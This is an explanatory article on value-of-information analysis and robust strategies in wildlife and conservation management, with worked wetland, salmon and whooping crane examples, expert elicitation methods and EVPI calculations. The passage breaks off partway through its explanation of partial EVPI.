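# Value-of-information analysis and robust strategies in resource management

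## The choice between acting now and learning first

Value-of-information analysis is a method for calculating how much a decision-maker can expect to gain by learning something before choosing. It is part of decision analysis, the theory and practice of choosing under uncertainty, and it came to the management of wildlife, fisheries, invasive species and land from business and economics. Typically, a manager has to choose a remedy before anyone has established the cause of the problem. For example, a bird population is falling, two biologists explain the decline differently, and there is money for only one action. The manager can act now on the better-supported explanation, or pay for a study and act later.

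Scientists tend to recommend studying a problem before acting. In *When do we need more data?*, Canessa, Guillera-Arroita and colleagues (2015) remark that applied ecologists continually call for further research because they assume that more information will lead to better decisions. Sometimes it does, but many environmental decisions are urgent, research can be expensive, and the results may be of little use to the person who has to decide. *When to Monitor and When to Act*, a paper on managing many sites with a limited budget, states in its abstract that "No decision, including the decision to monitor, is risk-free." The population may, for example, keep falling during the fieldwork.

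Value-of-information analysis rests on the observation that information improves a decision only if some possible result would lead the manager to choose differently. A study that could not change the manager's choice may still be good science, but it does not help the birds, and it uses money meant for helping them.

### A wetland with two possible problems

Suppose the number of waterbirds on a wetland has dropped, either because the wetland holds too little water for them or because predators are taking too many eggs and chicks. The manager can restore the water or control the predators, but cannot afford both. The objective is to have as many birds as possible once the action has had time to work.

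| Action | Water limits the birds (weight 0.6) | Predators limit the birds (weight 0.4) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore water | 100 birds | 40 birds | 76 birds |
| Control predators | 60 birds | 90 birds | 72 birds |

The rows are the actions the manager can take. The two middle columns are the hypotheses, the competing accounts of how the wetland works and how it will respond. Each hypothesis has a prior weight, the probability the manager gives it before getting any new information, and the weights add up to one. A weight of 0.6 on water means the manager thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that water is the limiting factor, not that water accounts for 60 per cent of the missing birds. An account in which both causes are at work together would be a third hypothesis, with its own column and weight.

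Each cell in those two columns holds a performance score, which measures how well one action does if one hypothesis is true. Here the score is a number of birds, but it can be in any unit that measures what the manager is trying to achieve. Williams and Johnson (2015), in *Value of information in natural resource management*, list several that managers use. For a hunted or fished population, the score can be the total harvest over many years. For an endangered species, it can be the probability that the species persists, and for an invasive species, the number of habitat patches still free of it.

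The expected value of an action is the average of its scores, with each score weighted by the probability of its hypothesis. In symbols, if p(h) is the prior weight of hypothesis h and V(a, h) is the score of action a under it, then

expected value of a = Σ p(h) × V(a, h),

where the sum runs over all the hypotheses. Restoring water comes to 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 40 = 76, and controlling predators to 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 90 = 72. On these figures the manager should restore the water. Nobody will ever count 76 birds as a result, since under these hypotheses the action produces either 100 or 40. The 76 is a way of comparing gambles.

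The margin is only four birds, and it depends on the weights. If the weights are 0.4 on water and 0.6 on predators, the result for restoring water falls to 64 birds and the result for controlling predators rises to 78.

Finding out which hypothesis is true might help here, because the best action differs between the columns. If water is the problem, restoring it gives 100 birds against 60; if predators are, controlling them gives 90 against 40. A manager who restores the water today has a 0.4 chance of having picked the wrong remedy, and a good enough study could prevent that mistake. If controlling predators yielded only 30 birds instead of 90 when predators are limiting (perhaps because the traps catch few of them), restoring water would be better in both columns, 100 against 60 and 40 against 30. The manager would be just as unsure about the cause of the decline, but studying the cause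 could not improve this decision. The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) quantifies the difference between the two cases.

The table should also include the option of doing nothing. Canessa and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which a threatened frog lives at a single site in a protected area, and managers could move 50 individuals to a second site to start a new population. The managers think there is a 0.5 probability that the second site has the chytrid fungus, which has driven declines and extinctions of amphibians around the world. If the fungus is absent, the protected area will hold 135 frogs after ten years. If it is present, the new population will fail, and only 55 frogs will remain because the original population lost the animals that were moved. Leaving the frogs alone keeps the number at about 100 either way. Moving them gives an expected value of 95 frogs,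 so on present knowledge the managers should leave them where they are, even though there is a 0.5 probability that moving them would be the better choice.

A risk-neutral decision-maker picks the action with the highest expected value, because for them a gain of ten birds exactly offsets an equally likely loss of ten. Many managers are not risk-neutral. If a wetland population of 40 were in danger of dying out, a manager might well regard a drop from 50 to 40 as far worse than a drop from 100 to 90. The standard remedy, which Canessa and colleagues also mention, is to replace the number of birds with its utility, a score for how much the decision-maker values each outcome, and then average as before.

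### Kinds of uncertainty

The uncertainty in the wetland table is about whether water or predators limit the birds, which somebody with enough time and money could find out. Risk analysts call this lack of knowledge epistemic uncertainty. Burgman (2014), in *Risk, assumptions and uncertainty*, includes in it measurement error, systematic error, doubt about models and subjective judgement. He separates it from natural variation, or aleatory uncertainty, which is unpredictable change in the world itself. For example, a study of what limits the birds will not show whether next spring will be wet or dry. The score of 100 birds is therefore best read as an average over good and bad years. Research can usefully show how widely bird numbers vary around that average, but it will not stop the variation.

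Burgman's third category, linguistic uncertainty, is easy to overlook. It arises when a word is ambiguous, vague, too general, or dependent on unstated context. If one expert fills in the wetland table using individual birds and another using breeding pairs, they may enter 100 and 50 for the same forecast and appear to disagree. Or the plan's goal may be to "restore" the wetland, with no mention of how deep the water must be or for how many months. Fieldwork cannot resolve this kind of uncertainty. The people involved have to agree on what they mean, preferably before anyone fills in the table.

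Epistemic uncertainty can concern the form of a model or its parameters. Whether water or predators limit the birds is a question about form, because the two explanations involve different causes. Someone who already accepts that water is the limit may still not know how many birds each extra hectare of flooded ground will support, and that number is a parameter.

Fisheries science has a well-known case in which both matter. Managers of a salmon stock need to know how many young fish will survive to join the adult stock (the recruits, R) for a given number of spawning adults, S. The Ricker curve, R = S × exp(a − bS), rises to a peak and then falls, so too many spawners leave fewer recruits. The Beverton–Holt curve, R = αS/(β + S), rises and levels off. In *Adaptive Management of Renewable Resources*, the fisheries scientist Carl Walters (1986) compares the two, using a = 1.96 and b = 0.44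 for the Ricker curve and α of about 9.0 and β = 1.3 for the Beverton–Holt curve. With 2 units of spawners, the curves give nearly the same number of recruits, 5.9 and 5.5, but with 6 units they give 3.0 and 7.4.

Walters also assumes that the environment pushes recruitment up or down by roughly a third in a typical year. At 2 units of spawners, that variation is much larger than the gap between the curves. A manager who has always kept the stock near that level could collect data for many years and learn the average recruitment there quite precisely, but little else. Walters points out that the data can reveal b, which governs how fast recruits per spawner fall as spawners increase, only if the number of spawners moves away from its usual level. Data from that one level also wouldn't show which curve is right, and the choice of curve determines whether letting many more fish spawn would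 be worthwhile or just waste catch. A study cannot remove chance variation, but the variation still affects the study's value because it delays the answer.

The boundaries between these categories are not firm. Walters uses a slightly different division: background noise, uncertainty about equations and their parameters, and structural uncertainty about which variables to consider. He says this division does not hold up under "close logical inspection". Apparent noise may turn out to have a pattern. For example, yearly changes in a wetland's water level look random to a manager who has only bird counts, but are much more predictable with the release schedule of the dam upstream.

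Structural uncertainty is difficult for any method that begins with a table of hypotheses, because the table can include only those that somebody has thought of. If a disease is killing the wetland birds and nobody has suggested it, the table has no column for disease, and the analysis assigns no value to a study's chance of discovering it. The abstract of *When to Monitor and When to Act* says that its method cannot account for the value of finding previously unknown threats through monitoring. Walters doubts that people could ever agree, even in principle, on how to plan for such surprises. That seems right, and it is a reason to treat a low calculated value of information as applying only to the listed hypotheses.

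### Where the method came from

Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer named the value of information in their 1961 book *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, and Williams and Johnson also credit them with many of its key expressions. In "Information Value Theory", published in 1966, the engineer Ronald Howard objected that the measure of information then in use, which came from the study of communication, depended only on probabilities. By that measure, two equally improbable events carry the same amount of information, even if one would ruin you and the other would hardly matter. Howard wanted a measure that also reflected what was at stake. The idea spread to economics, finance, medicine and engineering. A typical medical use, according to Canessa and colleagues, is deciding whether earlier detection of a cancer justifies the expense and discomfort of screening a whole population.

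Walters made the calculation part of a broader argument about natural resources. The traditional advice to managers was to invest in basic ecological research and meanwhile regulate harvests very cautiously. Walters objected that it was unclear how anyone would combine the separate findings into a prediction for the whole system, and that managers who always regulate a stock cautiously never learn how it would behave under any other kind of management. He also doubted that knowledge simply accumulates. The fisheries scientist W. E. Ricker once complained to him that salmon managers in 1978 seemed to use less information than their predecessors had twenty years earlier, despite far greater spending on research. The managers agreed, saying that conditions had changed so much that the old data no longer applied.

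Walters proposed instead to treat management itself as the experiment and to lay out the choices in a decision table. His example, which he calls much oversimplified, concerns the sockeye salmon of the Skeena River in British Columbia in the early 1960s. Artificial spawning channels would help more young fish reach the sea, but nobody had good data on whether more adults would return. The table gives his rough figures for the net value of the fishery in millions of dollars, assuming that the two hypotheses are equally likely.

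| Option | No increase in adults | Good increase in adults | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not build | 240 | 240 | 240 |
| Build the channel | 135 | 564 | 349.5 |
| Build a cheap temporary channel | 200 | 500 | 350 |

At first the only options were building the channel and doing nothing, and building had a clearly higher expected value. But it could also lose $105 million compared with doing nothing, and Walters thought this possibility would weigh more heavily on a real decision-maker than the averages suggest. He hoped the discomfort would lead people to look for another option, such as the temporary channel, which has practically the same expected value and a much smaller possible loss. He thought the literature on decisions had neglected this use of the table, in which exposing uncertainty prompts people to invent better options. This use may be as important as ranking the options,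 because a value-of-information calculation considers only the actions already listed, and a new action can be worth more than a new study.

Ecologists were slow to adopt value-of-information analysis. *Adaptive resource management and the value of information* (Williams, Eaton and Breininger, 2011) reported relatively few uses of the method in ecology and resource management, and almost none that considered the future effects of management decisions. Applications became more common from about then. Canessa and colleagues still judged the method underused in 2015, perhaps because managers found its notation unfamiliar and its calculations hard, and they published spreadsheets to help. *Using the value of information to improve conservation decision making* (Bolam, Grainger and colleagues, 2019) reviewed the field. Its searches found 1,225 papers, and it kept only those that applied the method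 to biodiversity conservation rather than just describing it. It concluded that use of the method was growing but still at an early stage.

### What "robust" means

A manager who cannot wait for a study, or does not think one worth the money, may look for a strategy that will do reasonably well whichever hypothesis is true. People call such a strategy robust, but the word has several meanings. Some mean that the strategy reaches an acceptable score under every hypothesis. Others mean that its worst score is at least as high as any alternative's. By that standard the wetland manager should control predators, whose worst result is 60 birds, rather than restore water, whose worst is 40, although restoring water has the higher expected value. Others ask how far a strategy falls short of the best action under each hypothesis. Williams and Johnson describe a harvest strategy for the pink-footed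 geese that breed in Svalbard, for which managers had nine rival population models. With equal weights on the models, knowing the right one would have improved the result by only 3 per cent on average, and they infer that the strategy should perform relatively well whichever model is correct. The average alone does not establish this, because a mean loss of 3 per cent could also come from no loss under eight models and a loss of 27 per cent of the average value under the ninth. Whether the strategy counts as robust depends on the criterion, so the word is clear only when its user names the criterion.

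## Framing the decision and obtaining the inputs

A real manager starts with a falling count and some competing opinions, and has to build the table that the wetland example supplied ready-made. The usual method is structured decision making, which works through the problem, the objectives, the alternatives, their consequences and the trade-offs before anyone chooses. Runge, Converse and Lyons (2011), in *Which uncertainty?*, say that the value-of-information calculation needs a set of hypotheses, a prior weight for each, and a prediction of how every action will turn out under every hypothesis. Canessa and colleagues add that the objectives and actions must be explicit. A mistake in any of these inputs carries through to the result without showing up in the arithmetic.

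### The five steps

The problem statement identifies who decides, what that person has the authority and money to do, when the choice is due, and whether it will recur. If the wetland manager must commit the budget by March and a study of nest predation needs two breeding seasons, the study is worth nothing to this decision, even if a table that ignores the date makes it look valuable. If the same choice comes up every year, the study could still improve later ones. A study's value also depends on the scope of the problem. Runge and colleagues analysed how to help whooping cranes on a refuge whose manager also had to consider other wildlife, visitors and running costs. He asked to see the crane problem solved by itself first, which is reasonable, but a study that looks valuable for cranes alone may be worth less once the other aims restrict what he can do.

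The manager uses the objectives to define what they want for its own sake and how to measure it, but can easily mistake a means for an objective. If the wetland plan's objective is "hectares under water", restoring the water is the best choice under both hypotheses and a study of the cause looks worthless, even though the biologists disagree about whether more water would bring back the birds.

Leaving out an alternative can make the calculated value of information too high or too low. Suppose the team dislikes trapping predators, so it lists only restoring the water and doing nothing. Doing nothing leaves 35 birds whatever the cause, while restoring the water leaves 100 under one hypothesis and 40 under the other. Restoring the water is better in both cases, so learning the cause could not change the choice, as it could if trapping were on the list.

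A missing option can also make information look too valuable. Perhaps the manager could build nesting islands in deep water, which would help with both problems and yield 95 birds if water is the limit and 85 if predators are. The islands come within five birds of the best remedy in either case, so a study of the cause could add five birds at most. Runge and colleagues developed their alternatives by asking the group what would work best if each hypothesis in turn were true. That question works well for finding specialised remedies but is less likely to produce an option like the islands, which are not the best choice under any single hypothesis.

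The fourth step is to predict the consequences, which fill the cells of the table. If a forecaster overestimates both actions in the same column by 20 birds, the difference between them stays the same, and so does the value of learning. Errors do harm when they affect one action more than another. As the earlier example showed, entering 30 birds instead of 90 for predator control where predators are limiting would make a useful study appear to have no value.

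Finally, the manager decides how much of one objective to give up for another. These trade-offs depend on the manager's values, so it is best to keep them separate from the scientific forecasts of consequences. Otherwise, experts' hopes for the birds may influence their predictions. Runge and colleagues used one panel for both tasks, but asked its members to reflect the decision-makers' values when they set the weights.

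### Turning several objectives into one score

Suppose the wetland manager also cares about cost and about the neighbours' farmland. Restoring the water costs $200,000 and floods 10 hectares of fields. Controlling predators costs $120,000 and floods none. Birds, dollars and hectares are the measurable attributes of the three objectives, and nobody can add them up as they stand. The first job is to rescale each one from 0 for the worst value in the table to 1 for the best:

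rescaled score = (value − worst) / (best − worst).

Bird numbers in the table run from 40 to 100, so 60 birds becomes (60 − 40) / (100 − 40) = 0.33.

The second step is to weight the attributes. In swing weighting, the manager imagines an outcome with every attribute at its worst value, and then outcomes that each improve just one attribute to its best value. The manager gives the worst outcome 0 points, the outcome with the most valuable improvement 100, and the others scores in between. Each attribute's weight is its score divided by the sum of the scores.

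| Imagined outcome | Birds | Cost | Farmland flooded | Points | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst on everything | 40 | $200,000 | 10 ha | 0 | – |
| Best on birds only | 100 | $200,000 | 10 ha | 100 | 0.625 |
| Best on cost only | 40 | $120,000 | 10 ha | 40 | 0.25 |
| Best on farmland only | 40 | $200,000 | 0 ha | 20 | 0.125 |

Restoring the water now scores 0.625 if water limits the birds and 0 if predators do. Controlling predators scores 0.625 × 0.33 + 0.25 + 0.125 = 0.583 in the first case and 0.896 in the second. With the prior weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the expected scores are 0.375 for restoring the water and 0.708 for controlling predators. Restoring the water was the better choice when only birds counted, but controlling predators now scores much higher.

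The weights also affect whether learning is worthwhile. With 40 points on the cost saving, restoring the water scores slightly higher than predator control if water is the limit, 0.625 against 0.583, so the best action depends on the cause. With 50 points, the scores would be 0.588 and 0.608. Predator control would then be best under both hypotheses, and a study of the cause would be worth nothing. Few people could say with confidence whether they meant 40 or 50, so the analyst should repeat the calculation with other plausible weights. Runge and colleagues tried each panel member's own weights and found that the preferred action never changed. That is a good check on the choice of action, but the value of learning needs to be checked separately.

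Asking about swings avoids the common mistake of saying that birds matter more than money without specifying how many birds and how much money. If the two actions differed in cost by only $5,000, the same manager would give that saving hardly any points. The weighting therefore has to come after the forecasts, and the manager has to redo it if a new alternative widens one of the ranges. The simple version also treats every extra bird as worth the same, so a manager who is not risk-neutral should convert the bird numbers to utilities first.

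Sometimes the objectives all serve one goal. Runge and colleagues point out that their four measures of crane performance, including the number of young per pair, all contribute to the population's persistence. A population model that predicted persistence could combine them without anyone having to choose weights.

### Filling in the consequences

The best source for a cell is the measured result of the same action at similar sites. Such data rarely cover every action under every hypothesis, but a population model can fill some of the gaps. Suppose the wetland has 50 birds now and 80 per cent of adults survive each year. If water is the limit and the manager restores it, each adult might add 0.3 young that survive to the next year. The population then grows by 10 per cent a year and reaches 50 × 1.1⁷ = 97 birds after seven years. If predators are the limit, each adult might add only 0.17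 young after the same restoration. The population then shrinks by 3 per cent a year, to 50 × 0.97⁷ = 40 birds. These results are close to the 100 and 40 in the table, and anyone who doubts them can check the survival and breeding rates behind them.

When some causes act through others, analysts often use a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each variable is a node with a few possible states and arrows run from causes to effects. Each node has a table of conditional probabilities, which give the chance of each of its states for every combination of its causes' states. A Bayesian decision network adds nodes for the manager's choices and for costs or benefits. Suppose planting willows gives a 0.7 chance of high-quality habitat, which supports 4 extra birds per acre, and a 0.3 chance of medium-quality habitat, which supports 2. The network then predicts 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 2 = 3.4 extra birds per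 acre, a type of calculation that real networks repeat many times.

Kotalik, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Networks to Inform Decisions for Ecological Restoration*, built one for Song Sparrows beside an abandoned mercury mine in the western United States. The case is stylised, so it illustrates the method but is not evidence about a real site. The clean-up has removed the mine waste, but the soil is poor, the birds have little vegetation to nest in, and mercury still reaches them through their prey. Managers can choose whether to add topsoil, whether to plant willows and whether to sow native herbaceous plants, which makes eight combinations.

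The network has 12 nodes and 372 conditional probabilities, which the team took from data, published studies and expert judgment. The treatments and the passage of time determine habitat quality. Habitat quality and the mercury in the birds' eggs determine how many more sparrows each acre supports. The model measures the gain in bird-years (one extra bird for one year), discounted at 3 per cent a year, so a bird ten years from now counts as 0.74 of a bird today. The target is 95 discounted bird-years per acre, enough to make up for the harm the mercury did.

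If the managers do nothing, the site takes 46 years to reach the target. All the treatments together take about 26 years and cost $23,375 an acre, while willows alone cost $10,625 an acre and take only three years longer. A manager would want to know how certain the three-year difference is before paying more than twice as much for it.

Kotalik and colleagues discuss value-of-information analysis as a use for such networks but do not calculate one. Their model already has most of the inputs, but it reports sparrows and dollars separately. An analyst would first have to combine the two, or set a target for sparrows and minimise the cost of meeting it. Kotalik and colleagues also suggest the nodes that most influence the outcome and are least well understood as candidates for further study. This is a useful screen, but it doesn't measure the value of information, because mercury could have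 a large effect on sparrow numbers while willows remained the best choice at every mercury level.

### Asking experts

For many cells there are no data and no trusted model, so the manager has to ask experts. In a meeting, experts tend to follow the most senior or most confident person, which structured elicitation tries to prevent. Many of its methods descend from the Delphi process, in which people answer separately, see one another's answers and then revise their own. Hemming, Burgman and colleagues describe one version, IDEA ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"), in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*.

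The organisers first write questions that state the place, date and units, and have at least two specialists check them for ambiguity. They recruit about 10 to 20 people with varied backgrounds. Each person then works alone to give the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and how confident they are that the truth lies between the two limits. The limits come first because people who begin with a best guess tend to stay too close to it.

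People choose their own level of confidence, so the analyst converts the ranges to a common level, often 80 per cent. If B is the best guess, L and U are the lower and upper limits, C is the stated confidence and S is the common level, then

new lower limit = B − (B − L) × S/C
new upper limit = B + (U − B) × S/C.

Suppose an expert predicts that predator control would result in 90 birds if predators are the problem, and is 60 per cent confident that the number would be between 60 and 110. Widening the range to 80 per cent confidence gives 50 to 117.

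Everyone then sees all the answers under code names and discusses why they differ. The aim is to share evidence and clear up misunderstandings, but nobody has to agree. Each person then gives a second private estimate, and the analyst combines these, usually by averaging the lower limits, best guesses and upper limits separately.

The ranges help show which cells could change the decision. In the wetland table, controlling predators becomes the better choice on present knowledge if that cell is above 100 birds, which is inside the expert's range. An analyst with only the best guess of 90 would not see how close the decision is. Using the range in a full calculation takes more care, because the answers to the four questions do not define a probability distribution. For example, an expert's best guess may be the most likely value, but the calculation needs the average.

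Experts can also supply the prior weights. In the crane study, each expert divided 40 points among eight hypotheses, and Runge and colleagues averaged the results. But an average can hide disagreement. Ten experts who each put a weight of 0.6 on water give the same average as five who put 1.0 on it and five who put 0.2, and a manager would want to know which had happened.

### How accurate the answers are

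Without such a procedure, people's ranges are far too narrow. McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv, in *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, report that ranges meant to have a 90 per cent chance of containing the truth typically contain it about half the time. In their first experiment, information technology professionals and students were about equally overconfident, because the professionals' ranges were centred closer to the truth but were also narrower.

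The four-part question reduces experts' overconfidence but does not eliminate it. *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts* (Speirs‐Bridge, Fidler and colleagues, 2010) found, in three studies of health experts and ecologists, that 80 per cent ranges contained the truth 68 per cent of the time. The experts were much less overconfident than those in earlier work.

*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* reports a test of the whole procedure on the Great Barrier Reef. Participants predicted 13 quantities that monitoring teams later measured, such as water turbidity and starfish density. Fifty-eight people in eight groups completed both rounds. The typical group's 80 per cent ranges contained the truth 69 per cent of the time in the first round and 77 per cent in the second. Neither years of experience nor self-rated expertise predicted accuracy.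 Women's ranges contained the truth 81 per cent of the time and men's 61 per cent, although the experts whom participants had recommended included more than twice as many men as women.

The improvement between rounds is encouraging but small, from nine correct ranges out of 13 (69 per cent) to ten (77 per cent). A perfectly calibrated forecaster would average 10.4, with a standard deviation of about 1.4, so such a forecaster could easily get either result by chance. Dharmarathne, Hanea and Robinson (2022), in *Are Experts Well-Calibrated?*, use simulations to show that tests on so few questions have little power to identify a well-calibrated expert.

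Discussion can greatly improve a group's estimate and still leave it too inaccurate for the decision. One of the reef questions asked how many crown-of-thorns starfish, which eat coral, divers would count per two-minute tow at one reef. One group's average fell from 10.16 in the first round to 0.32 in the second, after a discussion in which people corrected their mistakes, including one participant who had written 60 and meant 0.6. The true figure was 0.14. The Australian Institute of Marine Science treats 0.22 as the start of an outbreak, so a manager relying on the second estimate would still have prepared for an outbreak that had not begun.

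The method of combining experts' answers also matters. Suppose one expert expects 10 to 20 birds and another 40 to 50. Averaging the limits gives 25 to 35, a range that neither of them believes. Pooling their probability distributions instead keeps both opinions and gives a range of roughly 10 to 50. Hemming, Hanea and colleagues, in *Weighting and Aggregating Expert Ecological Judgements*, compared the two methods on the reef data. Averaged 90 per cent ranges contained the truth 77 per cent of the time and pooled ones 85 per cent, though the pooled ranges were much wider. Giving more weight to people who did well on test questions narrowed the pooled ranges with little loss of calibration, but the team warns that this will not always help. For value-of-information work, pooling seems safer because a range that is too narrow can exclude cases in which a different action would be best.

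### Whether the method assumes what it sets out to learn

Value-of-information analysis requires an estimate of every action's effect under every hypothesis before it can show a manager what is worth finding out. Runge and colleagues ask whether this is a "cruel catch-22". They reply that anyone who chooses rationally under uncertainty already relies on these judgments, and that the analysis only makes them explicit. A manager who restores the water without tabulating these estimates is still betting that water is the more likely problem, or that restoring it is worth the risk if it is not. They add that in adaptive management, where monitoring tests each prediction, the experts' estimates serve only as starting hypotheses.

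The reply answers the charge of circularity, because managers only need to work out what would follow if each hypothesis were true, without knowing which one is. The reply is less convincing on whether the numbers are good enough. A manager can sensibly believe that water is more likely to be the problem without having any view on whether the probability is 0.6 or 0.8, but the table requires a specific number.

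Overconfidence is a more serious difficulty because it tends to make learning look unnecessary. If the experts put a weight of 0.95 on water when the evidence supports only 0.6, the table shows a 1 in 20 chance of choosing the wrong remedy, so a study they need seems hardly worth the money. Trying other plausible weights gives some protection, but not against a hypothesis that everyone has overlooked.

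### When the table is too large

Two actions and two hypotheses require four predictions. The crane study had seven strategies, eight hypotheses and four measures of success, so a full set was 7 × 8 × 4 = 224 predictions from each expert, who could revise them twice. Hemming, Burgman and colleagues advise asking no more than 15 to 20 questions in a day of face-to-face work. At that rate, one round would take more than eleven days. Runge and colleagues asked only for best guesses, which saved time but did not record how uncertain each expert was.

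Some of the answers looked odd. In the panel's figures, leaving eggs in the nests came out better than killing biting flies, even on the assumption that the flies were driving cranes off their nests. Runge and colleagues could not tell whether the experts meant this, and suggest that tiredness, leftover ambiguity or an effect of averaging may have been responsible. They would have liked another round of review.

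The organisers can spread the questions over several weeks or divide them among groups of experts, but asking for less is often better. A panel can drop the least plausible hypotheses before predicting anything, or estimate a few survival and breeding rates and use a population model to calculate the cells. If even that is too much, it can rank uncertainties from rough scores without predicting outcomes.

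## Calculating the value of complete and partial knowledge

Once the table is complete, we can calculate how much it would help to know which hypothesis is true. A wetland manager who acts today restores the water and can expect 76 birds. Now suppose the manager could find out for certain what limits the birds before choosing. If it is water, the manager restores it and gets 100 birds. If it is predators, the manager controls them and gets 90. The manager thinks there is a 0.6 chance that the answer is water, so the expected result is 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 90 = 96 birds. The EVPI is the difference, 96 − 76 = 20 birds.

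In symbols,

EVPI = E_s[max_a U(a, s)] − max_a E_s[U(a, s)].

Here s is a hypothesis and U(a, s) is the performance score of action a under it. E_s is the average over the hypotheses, using their prior weights, and max_a is the highest value across the actions. The two terms apply the average and the maximum in different orders. E_s[max_a U(a, s)] is the expected score if the manager learns which hypothesis is true and then picks the best action for it. max_a E_s[U(a, s)] is the best expected score if the manager has to pick a single action without knowing which hypothesis is true. When a low score is good, as with the growth rate of a weed, the analyst takes minimums instead of maximums and reverses the subtraction. For an unknown that can take any value in a range, such as a survival rate, the average becomes an integral.

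The 20 birds are an expected gain, because there is a 0.6 chance that the answer only confirms the manager's plan and adds nothing, and a 0.4 chance that it saves 50 birds. No study of the cause can be worth more than this to the decision, so if waiting for the results would mean losing more than 20 birds, the manager should act now. When outcomes are measured in money, the EVPI is the most that a risk-neutral manager should pay for the answer. An EVPI in birds has to be converted to money first. A manager who would pay $1,000 for each extra bird should pay at most $20,000 for a perfect answer, and less for a real study, which might be wrong.

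### The expected cost of choosing wrongly

The same 20 birds can also be calculated from regret, which is how far an action's result falls short of the best action's under the hypothesis that turns out to be true.

| Action | Regret if water limits the birds (weight 0.6) | Regret if predators limit the birds (weight 0.4) | Expected regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore water | 0 birds | 50 birds | 20 birds |
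| Control predators | 40 birds | 0 birds | 24 birds |

Restoring the water has the higher expected score and therefore the lower expected regret, which equals the EVPI. This always holds because an action's expected regret is the average of the best scores, which is 96 whichever action is evaluated, minus that action's expected score. The EVPI is therefore the loss the manager can expect from acting without perfect information.

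The EVPI cannot be negative because it is an average of regrets, and no regret is below zero: the best action under a hypothesis scores at least as well as any other. The manager can always ignore the new information and carry on as planned. A real study can still leave the manager worse off, because it takes time and money, which the EVPI does not subtract.

The EVPI is zero when the current choice is the best one, with no regret, under every hypothesis with a weight above zero. Restoring the water met this condition in the earlier variation where trapping worked badly.

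The EVPI also depends on the prior weights. If p is the weight on water, the EVPI is 40 × p birds when p is below about 0.56 and 50 × (1 − p) birds when p is above it. It peaks at about 22 birds at the threshold, where the two actions have equal expected scores, and falls to 2.5 birds at p = 0.95. Adding new options can change the EVPI too. Including the nesting islands, which have an expected score of 91, reduces it to 5 birds and gains the manager 15 birds on average without any research.

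### Nest failure in whooping cranes

Runge and colleagues applied the same calculation to a much larger table in their study of whooping cranes. The species is endangered, with fewer than 400 birds in the wild in 2008. From 2001, conservationists released captive-bred young to found a new population that would nest in Wisconsin and winter in Florida. By October 2009 it had about 86 birds, and the adults were surviving well but hardly breeding. Between 2005 and the spring of 2009, the cranes laid eggs in 41 nests, of which three hatched chicks and one produced a chick that fledged. In most failures, the parents abandoned the nest while still incubating, and nobody knew why.

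In March 2009 the manager of the Necedah National Wildlife Refuge, where the cranes nested, held a four-day workshop with crane specialists. They listed 34 possible explanations and kept the eight that they found most plausible. They also developed seven strategies:

- carry on as before and wait for the birds to mature;
- kill the black flies that harass incubating cranes;
- swap the eggs for captive-laid ones that are closer to hatching, so that the parents need to sit for less time;
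- restore meadows, which would provide more food;
- lower the water and burn vegetation in April, also to provide food;
- stop salvaging eggs from nests that look abandoned;
- keep people away from the nests.

Ten experts predicted each strategy's average performance under each hypothesis over the ten years after the strategy was fully introduced. They predicted the number of pairs with territories, the number of young fledged per pair, adult survival during the breeding season, and the birds' body condition before migration. Swing weighting gave these four objectives 13.4, 59.9, 16.3 and 10.4 per cent of the total weight in a combined score that runs from 0 to 1.

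| Hypothesis for the nest failures | Prior weight | Score of restoring meadows | Best strategy and its score | Weight × shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds are still too young | 0.094 | 0.735 | Restore meadows, 0.735 | 0 |
| Black flies | 0.291 | 0.373 | Stop egg salvage, 0.589 | 0.0629 |
| Rearing by costumed humans | 0.119 | 0.429 | Keep people away, 0.485 | 0.0067 |
| Too little food on the refuge | 0.228 | 0.992 | Restore meadows, 0.992 | 0 |
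| Too little food in winter or on migration | 0.059 | 0.466 | Restore meadows, 0.466 | 0 |
| Too little food in both places | 0.066 | 0.792 | Restore meadows, 0.792 | 0 |
| Egg salvage | 0.044 | 0.436 | Swap eggs, 0.662 | 0.0099 |
| Human disturbance | 0.100 | 0.363 | Swap eggs, 0.740 | 0.0377 |
| Weighted total | | 0.590 | 0.707 | 0.117 |

Restoring meadows had the highest expected score, 0.590, compared with 0.475 for the April drawdown and burning. A manager who knew the cause in advance could choose the best strategy for it, which would raise the expected score to 0.707. The EVPI is therefore 0.707 − 0.590 = 0.117, an improvement of 19.9 per cent. The last column splits this figure by hypothesis, and all of it comes from the four hypotheses under which restoring meadows would be the wrong choice.

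Almost all of the improvement would be in reproductive success. Restoring meadows gave the most territorial pairs under every hypothesis, so the EVPI would be zero for a manager who cared only about pairs. Perfect information would raise expected adult survival only from 0.934 to 0.936, and body condition from 3.050 to 3.057 on a five-point scale. But it would raise the fledging rate by about a quarter, from 0.185 to 0.232 young per pair. Learning the cause could improve fledging this much because restoring meadows had the highest average fledging rate across the eight hypotheses but was not the best strategy under any of them.

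A gain of 0.117 on a combined scale has no obvious monetary value. Runge and colleagues did not try to assign one, because they thought whooping cranes were important enough that the information was clearly worth its cost. The gain is easier to judge from the fledging rates. With 15 pairs on the refuge, about what the experts expected, an extra 0.047 young per pair each year comes to seven more young cranes in ten years. That is a lot for a population that had fledged one chick in five breeding seasons, provided that a study could identify the cause.

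The EVPI also assumes that one of the eight hypotheses is true. Runge and colleagues point out that the calculation may overstate the value of information if the truth is a blend of several hypotheses, presumably because a compromise strategy suits a blend of causes quite well. The calculation may understate the value if the truth is far from all eight. They also left out the time each strategy would take. Spraying for flies can show results quickly, while a restored meadow may take years to make a difference, and this difference in timing could change the value of learning considerably.

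### The value of answering one question

No refuge could investigate eight hypotheses at once, so the manager also needs to know which of them to test first. Partial EVPI gives the expected gain from removing one part of the uncertainty while the rest remains. If i stands for the answer to the question under study and r for everything that stays unknown, then

partial EVPI = E_i[max_a E_r|i[U(a, i, r)]] − max_a E_s[U(a, s)].

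To calculate the value of information, the analyst takes each possible answer, updates the weights on whatever is still unknown, works out the expected score of every action and picks the highest. The analyst then averages these highest scores over the possible answers and subtracts the expected score of acting now.

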